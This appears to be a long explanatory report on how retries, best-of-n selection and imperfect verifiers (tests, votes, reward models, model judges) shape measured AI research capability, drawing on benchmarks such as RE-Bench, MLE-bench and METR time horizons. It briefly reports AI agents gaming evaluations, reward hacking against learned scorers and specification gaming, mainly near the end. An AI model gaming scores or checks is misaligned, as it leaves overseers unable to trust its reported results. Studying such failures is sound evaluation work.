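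On the same data, the beta forecast was about four points too low for CodeContests. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators separately report the scores they measured, the range of larger-k scores compatible with those measurements, and any forecast that depends on an assumed distribution. Evaluators who included a pass@1,000 score based on 16 runs in a system card would need to label it as a forecast.

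### Ruling out a rare success

When an agent fails every run, testers can still put an upper bound on its success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. The approximation is good for more than about 30 runs. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

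Twenty failures in a row at the training script would therefore not rule out a true success rate of 14%, and an agent with that rate has a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 20 runs. Suppose the company plans to make 20 attempts in its own work and wants 95% confidence that the chance of any success is below 10%. It would need to see about 570 failures in a row in testing. At $10 a run, that is $5,700 for a single task, and many research tasks cost far more than $10 to attempt.

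Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects does not show that a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For AI, the equivalent question is whether the verifier would have recognised a success. In tests by Brown and colleagues, Llama 3 70B failed one GSM8K problem in all 10,000 attempts. The 3/n rule would put its success rate below 0.03%, but the answer key was wrong. They also found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

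### When attempts fail together

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose that on nine days out of ten, a fault in the company's computing cluster makes the training script impossible to speed up, and that on the tenth day each run has a 50% chance of success. The average success rate is then 5%. Twenty runs on 20 randomly chosen days have a 64% chance of at least one success, but 20 runs on the same day have only a 10% chance, because the fault, if present, makes all of them fail.

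Rerunning a model seems to cause little correlation between attempts. Bay and Yearick examined five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. Its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. Differences between problems mattered much more. When they pooled attempts across problems in the *Large Language Monkeys* data, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.4 to 0.6, because the problem was easy or hard for both attempts.

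They convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of attempts, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even 10,000 attempts per problem count as only about two independent ones for estimating a model's average score. Testers can estimate the average more precisely by adding tasks. This limit doesn't apply to pass@k, because more attempts can still produce the first success on a hard problem.

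A blind spot therefore shows up mainly as a very low p on particular tasks. The model makes the same wrong assumption each time, so another hundred attempts mostly repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes an extreme case in a small language model working as an agent, where 31% of failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. Deleting the failed step didn't help, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake, so the agent chose the same action again. Telling the agent not to repeat itself didn't help either, but blocking repeats made it try different actions. Stronger models probably get stuck less often, but they also start every new attempt from the same instructions.

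The remedy is to vary the attempts by raising the temperature or changing the prompt, scaffold or model. If 300 attempts with one prompt and one scaffold all fail, that rules out a 1% success rate only for that combination. A single run with a better prompt might still succeed, even if another 300 runs with the original prompt would fail.

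## When can the successful attempt be picked out?

A research team that wants a faster training script can use only one of the k attempts, so pass@k overstates how often the team gets a successful script unless the team can tell which attempt succeeded. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this shortfall the generation-verification gap, defined as pass@k minus the share of tasks on which the returned attempt is correct, and only a perfect verifier is sure to close it.

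The chance of returning a correct result is pass@k multiplied by the chance that the selector picks a correct attempt when there is one. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, gives an example with a budget of 12 units, where each attempt uses one unit and has a 20% chance of being correct. A weaker selector uses 0.1 units per attempt and picks a correct attempt 65% of the time when one exists, while a stronger selector uses 0.8 units per attempt and does so 95% of the time. The budget allows ten attempts with the weaker selector, which returns a correct result 58% of the time. It allows only six with the stronger selector, but the success rate rises to 70%.

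Measured gaps vary widely. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had language models judge software repairs. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, used a vote weighted by a trained scorer, and Bay and Yearick used a plain vote on two mathematics benchmarks. The last column below shows what share of the gain from one attempt to pass@k each selector kept.

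| Task and model | Attempts | One attempt | Pass@k | Returned | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 78% |
| Hard geometry, Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 24.2% | 68.9% | 38.0% | 31% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% | 30% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 77% | 100% | 87% | 43% |

For 89% of the software repairs that the system still missed, none of the eight attempts was correct, so a better selector could not have helped. In the other three rows, the user did not get most of the benefit that pass@k indicated.

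### Rare successes and a fairly good verifier

Suppose an agent succeeds at a research task 1% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of good work and 5% of bad work. On average, 1,000 attempts produce 10 good results and 990 bad ones, and the verifier accepts 9.5 of the good ones and 49.5 of the bad ones. Only about 16% of the accepted work is good, even though pass@1,000 is almost 100%.

Trying 10,000 times gives 95 true acceptances and 495 false ones, which is still 16%. If p is the chance that an attempt is good, t the chance that the verifier accepts good work and f the chance that it accepts bad work, then:

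share of accepted work that is right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts, n, does not appear in the formula. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance of returning a right result when the system picks at random among the accepted attempts. That chance is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt (here 5.9%).

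| Attempts | Pass@n | Chance of returning a right result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.95% |
| 20 | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 16% |

At 20 attempts the verifier's errors cost fairly little. By 100 attempts they have set a ceiling that no amount of computing will lift.

To raise the ceiling, a lab has to improve the verifier or the agent. If the verifier accepted all good work, rather than 95% of it, the ceiling would rise only to 17%. Cutting false acceptances from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 91%. With the original verifier, an agent that succeeded 10% of the time would raise it to 68%. False rejections matter less than false acceptances because the agent can try again after a false rejection, while a false acceptance ends the search with the wrong result.

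A verifier with a 16% hit rate can still be useful as a first filter. An engineer who checked the 59 accepted attempts by hand would find nine or ten good ones without having to check the other 941. But if a lab acts on acceptances without a further check, Emadi's formulas imply that each extra attempt in this example does more harm than good once the harm from a wrong result exceeds about a fifth of the value of a right one. This is true even if computing is free.

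### Tests

A proof checker comes close to the ideal, since it accepts only proofs that follow from the stated assumptions. Software tests are weaker because they only cover the cases someone thought to include.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on simple programming problems that come with two sets of tests. They used the smaller set as the verifier and the larger one to determine whether a program was correct. One problem was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the smaller set had no decimals. Programs that passed the smaller set failed the larger one more often when they came from weaker models. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

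The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. In the 1,000-attempt example, this share stays constant because every attempt is at the same task. Across many tasks, later acceptances come increasingly from the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, and the cost of computing was ignored, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models Stroebl and colleagues compared. The models are old and the problems easy by current standards, and the share rose much more slowly for some models, so the limit of five can't be assumed to hold for research tasks.

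Iyengar used the same kind of data to measure how often the tests accept a wrong program. On one benchmark they accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but subtler ones, and a larger share of them gets past a fixed set of tests. A lab therefore has to measure its tests' error rate again for each new model.

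### Measured scores

Much of AI research produces a numerical result, such as training time or a model's error rate. The best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck, so picking the best number can mislead, even though it seems safer than trusting a pass mark. Suppose 20 rewritten scripts each take 60 minutes on average, and timings vary with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The fastest of the 20 timings will be about 56 minutes on average, and the apparent 4-minute improvement will be entirely noise. Timing the fastest script again removes most of this error.

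Whether more attempts help depends on how common very large scoring errors are. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed scores made up of true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score is good evidence of quality, and more attempts keep helping. If very large errors are somewhat more common, the benefit levels off. If they are common enough, picking the top-scoring attempt eventually does no better than picking one at random.

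For example, if a faulty timer records a time close to zero for one run in 200, a lab that picks the fastest of 20 runs has about a 10% chance of picking a mistimed one. With 1,000 runs, the chance is over 99%.

Gui and colleagues also found that if the errors are largest on the poorest attempts, choosing the top score can give worse results than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. This happened with the scripts in the earlier example that ran in 30 minutes by skipping data, because skipping data made them both bad and fast. Timing them again would not have exposed the problem, since they really do run that fast.

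### Majority votes

Where no test or score exists, a lab can run the model many times and take the most common answer. This works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer in more than 10%, a large enough vote is almost always right. But if one particular mistake comes up in 40% of attempts, a large enough vote almost always picks that mistake. A single attempt would still be right 30% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy in this case, and adding more votes lowers it further.

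Bay and Yearick prove that, as attempts increase, the vote's accuracy across a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. On MATH-500, the vote reached its ceiling of 45% by about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On the others that the vote got right, the correct answer was the most common because the mistakes were spread over different answers. Iyengar reports a similar plateau for Llama 3 8B on the MATH benchmark, where the vote stayed near 43% while pass@k climbed to 98%.

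Voting is a particularly poor way to find an occasional success. If an agent is right 5% of the time, the right answer wins the vote only if no single wrong answer turns up more often. In Yue and Qu's geometry problems, selection did worst when the right answer appeared only once or twice among 16 attempts, even though a trained scorer weighted the votes. Voting also requires answers that can match, and two good training scripts will rarely be the same line for line.

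### Learned scorers and model judges

A learned scorer, often called a reward model, is trained to predict how good a piece of work is. A model judge is a general language model asked to do the same. Both can assess work that has no test, but they miss some kinds of errors.

Choosing the top-scoring attempt out of many favors attempts that fall in those blind spots. Gui and colleagues calculate that with 64 attempts, about half of all picks come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A scorer flaw that affects one attempt in 100 can therefore decide half the results, although it would barely change the scorer's average accuracy. This can happen even if the agent doesn't try to cheat, because some honest mistakes happen to score well. Deliberate reward hacking adds more high-scoring failures.

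*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a winner's curse that grows with the number of attempts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the typical pattern, in which true quality rises at first as attempts increase, then falls while the scorer's ratings keep rising. Quality kept improving when the paper applied pessimism, a rule that steers away from unfamiliar attempts whose scores are uncertain. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to best-of-n. It measures how often the chosen answer beats another answer in a comparison, and offers a simple variant that provably avoids the decline.

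The decline may be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task set with a learned scorer, using 32 attempts per problem. The top-scored attempts were worse than average in only six pairings, but all six were in code generation, the closest of the five task sets to AI research. With one of those scorers, the top-rated program out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a program picked at random.

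Adding judges helps less than it could because they tend to make the same mistakes. If a second verifier had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, requiring both to accept would raise the share of accepted work that is right from 16% to 78% in the 1,000-attempt example. But Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which nine judge models were worth only about two independent votes.

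How much extra judging helps depends on the subject. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 64 attempts to choose from, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using just one raised the share of right results by 4.8 points. On MATH-500 it made almost no difference, because the extra calls were about as likely to confirm wrong answers as right ones.

A lab can also combine many weak verifiers and give more weight to the accurate ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 learned scorers and judges, estimating each one's accuracy mostly from how they agreed and disagreed. When used to choose among attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, the combination averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. When Iyengar reused the combined scores on attempts by a similar model, picking the top-scoring attempt worked well on MATH-500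 (86% to 93%) but reached only about 43% on GPQA, less than a single judge call achieved.

How well a judge selects also depends on what it can see. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a judge access to the rest of the program's code, the share of the possible gain it achieved on a fixed pool of software repairs rose from 24% to 40%. They also found cases where a judge tended to favor incorrect attempts over correct ones, so selection lowered the score.

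A judge can lower the success rate when there is only one attempt to judge. In one of Iyengar's tests, an agent's single attempt at a software repair was right 32.5% of the time. Requiring a judge's approval cut that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

### Checking each step

All these methods choose among finished attempts. Retries help far more if a verifier can check work along the way. Suppose a project has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. Without checks, it gets all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

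If the lab now adds a perfect check after each step and allows up to three tries, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which has a 0.2^3 = 0.8% chance. The whole project then succeeds 0.992^10 = 92% of the time and takes about 12 single-step tries instead of ten. If the lab could check only the finished project, it would need 23 complete runs, or 230 steps, for the same chance of at least one success. An evaluator who scored only finished projects, run without intermediate checks, would report an 11% success rate for an agent that could reach 92% in a lab with good checks.

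The check does not have to be perfect. The verifier that accepts 95% of good work and 5% of bad work did badly when only 1% of attempts were good. When 80% are good, it has much less bad work to let through, and almost 99% of the steps it accepts are right. With up to three tries per step, the project comes out right 78% of the time. About 12% of the projects that reach the end contain an undetected mistake.

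Small error rates still add up over a long project. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the chance of failure is at most the number of steps multiplied by the highest chance of failure at any one step, even if later steps depend on earlier ones. To guarantee a failure rate below 5% this way, each step must fail less than 0.5% of the time in a ten-step project and less than 0.05% of the time in a 100-step project. This part of their work is theoretical, as their experiments mostly tested choosing among finished attempts. They also point out that a verifier for finished work may be useless for partial work. A test suite can run a complete program but may be of little use for checking a half-written one.

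A verifier that checks only the final answer can also accept faulty reasoning. For each of 195 geometry problems that a small model had answered correctly at least once, Yue and Qu took one attempt with the right answer and had GPT-5.4 judge whether its reasoning followed from the given facts, without telling it which answers were right. GPT-5.4 found the reasoning sound in 12 cases and faulty in 181, and was unsure about the other two. A verifier that compared only the final numbers would have accepted all 195. Human reviewers checked 20 of the study's verdicts and agreed with all of them. Stronger models probably reach right answers through sound reasoning more often.

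## What happened when agents got more attempts at research tasks?

In the main experiments of 2024, agents made good use of extra time by starting over repeatedly. By 2026, the newest models often got more out of one long run than from several shorter ones. Retries still help, but many now happen inside what evaluators count as a single attempt.

### Half-hour runs against eight-hour experts

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, has seven research engineering tasks. One closely resembles the training script example. In it, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing the resulting model. METR had 61 human experts make a total of 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong solution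 that METR had prepared.

METR compared agents and people at equal total time. An agent with eight hours could spend them on one long run or on 16 half-hour runs, each starting fresh, and only the best score counted. This is best-of-n with the task's own score as the verifier, though METR calls it best-of-k. For people, METR also used the best of several attempts for totals beyond eight hours, so the 32-hour human result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, usually by four different people.

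With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

The agents' early lead came from speed. An agent could write and test a solution within minutes, while an expert might spend much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code. An expert who understood the problem well but had not yet improved anything scored zero, so "four times" probably exaggerates the difference in skill.

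People who worked for longer could use in the seventh hour what they had learned in the third. Each half-hour run had no access to the earlier ones, so more runs helped only if one of them happened to go better. If the scores of single runs follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above, so each quadrupling of the time adds less than the one before. Four experts are also likely to try four different approaches, whereas 64 runs of one model may all miss the same things.

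The 2024 comparison is now out of date, because the best models have nearly saturated the test. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset, which draws on METR's published run logs, records each run as a success or a failure. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the leading models in the 2024 comparison, has a success rate of about 1%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 97%. Newer models don't always do better than older ones, though. GPT-5.3-Codex is at 25%, below GPT-5's 38%.

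Evaluators can therefore no longer learn much about retries from RE-Bench. On a single task, eight attempts help most when one attempt succeeds about a quarter of the time, raising the chance of at least one success from 26% to 91%. When one attempt succeeds 97% of the time, retries can add at most three percentage points. To measure how much retries help a current model, evaluators need tasks that it usually fails.

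### One medal or two

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how much agents gained from retries. It used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent won a medal if its entry would have earned one on the real leaderboard. Bronze required finishing in the top 40% in the smallest competitions and the top 10% in the largest. Each attempt lasted up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics chip.

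The last column below shows what the average one-attempt rate would have implied if every competition had been equally hard.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16.9% | 34.1% with eight | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 17.0% with six | 42% |

The figures are fairly reliable estimates of pass@k, because Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times on each competition. Retries doubled the share of competitions with a medal, but both models scored far below the figures in the last column because the competitions varied so much in difficulty.

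Separate attempts also appeared to be a better use of time than longer runs. GPT-4o's medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours for one attempt instead of 24. With six separate attempts, which take up to 144 hours in total, it reached 17.0%. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, however, because pass@6 awards a medal if any of six entries earns one, while the 100-hour run is scored on a single entry.

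The agents could check that an entry was in a valid format, but could not see its score. Human contestants on Kaggle can often submit up to five entries a day and see each one's score on a public leaderboard. A team that ran o1-preview eight times would have had to choose among the entries by testing them on data it had set aside. Its medal rate would probably have been between 16.9% and 34.1%, depending on how well it chose.

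Even the one-attempt figures include a lot of retrying. Both models ran in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, which keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out or it has produced 500 candidates. OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. GPT-4o won medals in 4.4% of attempts with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. AIDE's longer run of retries is probably one reason for the difference, although its design for this kind of task must have helped too.

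Papers on more recent agents report much higher scores from single runs, but these scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.7% with one run per competition, well above o1-preview's rate with eight. It covers only seven competitions, all from the least complex of the benchmark's three tiers. The agent won medals in six of them, and one more failure would have cut the rate to 71%.

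*Praxist* (2026) returned to all 75 competitions and counted one final result for each, treating a missing score as no medal. This is a stricter test, but a single pass through the benchmark cannot show how much results vary between runs, which anyone estimating the value of retries needs to know.

### Longer runs, more submissions and fresh starts

McFadyen and colleagues, at AISI, distinguished the kinds of extra attempt more carefully than the earlier studies did. They analysed 12 models across seven benchmarks, the five described earlier and two sets of hacking tests. None of these benchmarks tests AI research itself. The closest are SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, in which agents complete tasks through a command line.

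The table shows average gains in percentage points. The first column of gains compares the token budgets that other evaluators typically use with the larger ones in this study. The second compares a run's first submission with its best. The third compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Larger budget | More submissions | Ten runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
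| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

The FrontierMath figures are the least reliable because they come from only 12 problems. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the researchers counted any answer that scored above the median as correct.

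The software rows matter most for a research threshold. Other evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens per run on SWE-Bench Pro, and nearly doubling that limit added almost nothing, while letting the model submit another answer added 14 points. An evaluator that allows many tokens but only one submission could therefore miss most of the available gain.

AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The software gains in the table are small because they start from budgets that were already large.

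Feedback mattered less for software than for expert questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. This is probably because an agent repairing software can run the code and see what happens, while the exam gave models no tools. A model answering an open question would not be told whether its answers were right, like the models that gained 9 points on the exam.

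Most of the benefit of repeated attempts on SWE-Bench Pro came within three or four submissions. After that, models tended to repeat themselves. The researchers ended a run once a model had given three or more equivalent answers in a row, and at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench ended for this reason. Models therefore usually made far fewer distinct attempts than the 999 submissions they were allowed.

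These gains were all measured by counting a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not know which one. In a separate check on the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues scored only the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because a model that had a correct repair usually kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

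Several fresh runs did better than one long run only when each fresh run was long enough. On HealthBench, ten runs overtook one long run once the total budget passed about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, that took a total of 23 to 30 million tokens, or more than 2 million per run. With a smaller total, most of the ten runs end before the repair is finished.

### Why fixed budgets understate newer models

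The newest models gained the least from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run of the same total length, even though only one of the ten had to succeed. Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. Across all five benchmarks, the benefit of splitting tended to shrink with each generation, although six models are too few to establish a firm trend.

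Newer models seem to correct more of their mistakes within a run, so the length of the run matters more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly small budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

AISI's explanation is that on its hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An older model loses little because it would have failed those tasks anyway, but a newer model that could have finished them also scores zero on them.

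The effect is large enough to change how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, time horizons on AISI's hacking tasks grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with the smaller budget and about 4 hours with the larger one. A company that kept the same budget for each new model to make comparisons fair would underestimate how fast its models were approaching a threshold.

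Across most of the benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. But every model levelled off early on HealthBench, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solved it, to exclude luck. This is one of the few explicit rules for handling one-off successes, and it is demanding. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run would meet it about 2% of the time. At 20% per run it would meet it 26% of the time, and at 50%, 81% of the time. The agent that speeds up the training script once in 20 runs would almost certainly fail, even if its owner could easily pick out the good script.

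Most published scores lack the detail needed to apply such a rule. The same researchers reviewed 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards for the five main benchmarks and found that 34 didn't give the number of independent runs per task, 28 didn't give the number of submissions allowed per run, and 42 gave no token budget.

### METR's longer tasks

METR's software tasks had also become too easy by early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had too few long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses rather than measurements.

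In November, METR reported results on a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, whereas in 2024 people had overtaken the agents on similar work by the eighth hour.

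A time horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate, so an occasional success gets no special credit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method, which fits a curve for each agent relating its chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs. At the standard 50% success rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails in about half of its attempts at tasks that take an expert 27 hours.

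The horizon is an average, so it doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. With five attempts at each 27-hour task, the model would solve 97% of them if it had an even chance on every one, but still only half if it always solved the same half and never the rest. A company would also need the results for individual tasks to know how much retries could help.

People also fail at these tasks, but METR's original analysis measured a task's length as the average time of only those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changes by less than 10%. An expert who spends ten hours on each attempt and fails half the time spends 20 hours per success on average. Any threshold that compares agents with research staff and counts the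 agents' failed runs should also count the staff's failed attempts.

METR's new set also included work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Retries might eventually yield a useful evaluation, but staff would have to read through the useless ones to find it.

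### The score that comes with the test

Nearly all the gains from extra attempts in these experiments come from tasks with a ready-made score. RE-Bench measures the result, MLE-bench has a leaderboard, and SWE-Bench Pro has prewritten tests. Even when the agent can't see the score, the evaluator uses it to find the successful attempt. Someone also had to choose the problem and decide what would count as solving it, which is often a large part of real research.

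Models look weaker on tasks from an actual workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and people graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

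Among other weaknesses, Hong found that the models tended to rely on their first attempt at research tasks and preferred their own output to better work by people. A company could get around the first weakness by launching 20 runs itself, but the second would make the same models unreliable judges of which run to keep.

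## Which research tasks can a lab check automatically?

A lab can score some of its research automatically. It can time a program, run a test suite, or measure a trained model's loss (how badly it predicts data it has not seen). Other experiments are just as easy to score, but they use a small model, and the result may not hold for a large one. Some work, such as choosing a question or deciding whether a finding is sound, doesn't produce a number.

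| Work | Automatic check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | Running time, plus a test of the output | Timing noise, shortcuts outside the test |
| Lowering loss with a fixed amount of computing | Loss on data held back from training | Lucky runs |
| Repairing or extending software | Test suite | Untested behaviour, code that is hard to maintain |
| Finding a better training method | Scores on small models | Whether the gain survives at full scale |
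| Choosing questions, designing studies, interpreting results | None with a known error rate | Almost anything |

Evaluators have mostly studied work that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tests and demonstrations as examples, of which 12 use an automatic verifier and three rely on human reviewers.

### Speed and loss

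Anthropic gives successive models the same task of speeding up some training code. In May 2025, its best model made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast, according to the web summary *AI R&D Automation*, while a skilled person can make it about four times as fast in four to eight hours. The speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so a company shouldn't expect a similar gain on code that its engineers have already tuned. But because every model had the same task, the improvement from one model to the next is real.

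Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is designed around this kind of check. A language model proposes changes to a program or algorithm, an automatic evaluator scores each candidate, and an evolutionary search builds further proposals on the better ones. Kirgis and colleagues list it as having improved results on both mathematical and computing problems. Because the system discards proposals that fail, a success rate of one in 20 would be good enough.

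Even simple measurements need some care. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The leaderboard accepts a tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same baseline passes Prime Intellect's stricter verification only at 3,290. This difference of about 1% matters little for the latest record claim of 2,600 steps, which is about 21% below 3,290, but it would matter a great deal to a lab collecting many improvements of 1% each.

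*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with a small image-recognition model. The testers ran each solution 200 times, which makes the random error in the average about 14 times smaller than in a single run. Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. Every run of both older models cut the baseline's 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. The verifier was very reliable, but more attempts by either older model would probably have found the same small gain again.

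People also get more done on such tasks with a newer model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, much like the 60-minute script in the earlier example. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Both groups had AI help, so the 1.8-fold speed-up measures the difference between the two models rather than the total benefit of using AI.

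### Why mathematics is easier

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Earlier failed attempts don't affect whether the final proof is correct, so a lab could let an agent fail a million times and lose only computing time.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Checking a statement and its definitions takes far less work than checking a thousand pages of argument.

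Most AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker. "This training method works better" is a claim about how experiments will turn out, including ones that nobody has run yet, and it can't be derived from axioms. Success at proving theorems after many retries is therefore weak evidence that retries would work as well for inventing training methods.

### When a small-scale result does not carry over

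Labs try most ideas on small models because training a large one costs too much. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. Scores ran from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for reaching the strong model's full potential. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The experiment used open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the improvement disappeared when Anthropic applied the best method to its own production model.

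The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, but the disappointing result could have occurred without cheating, because an accurate small-scale score can still be a poor predictor of full-scale results.

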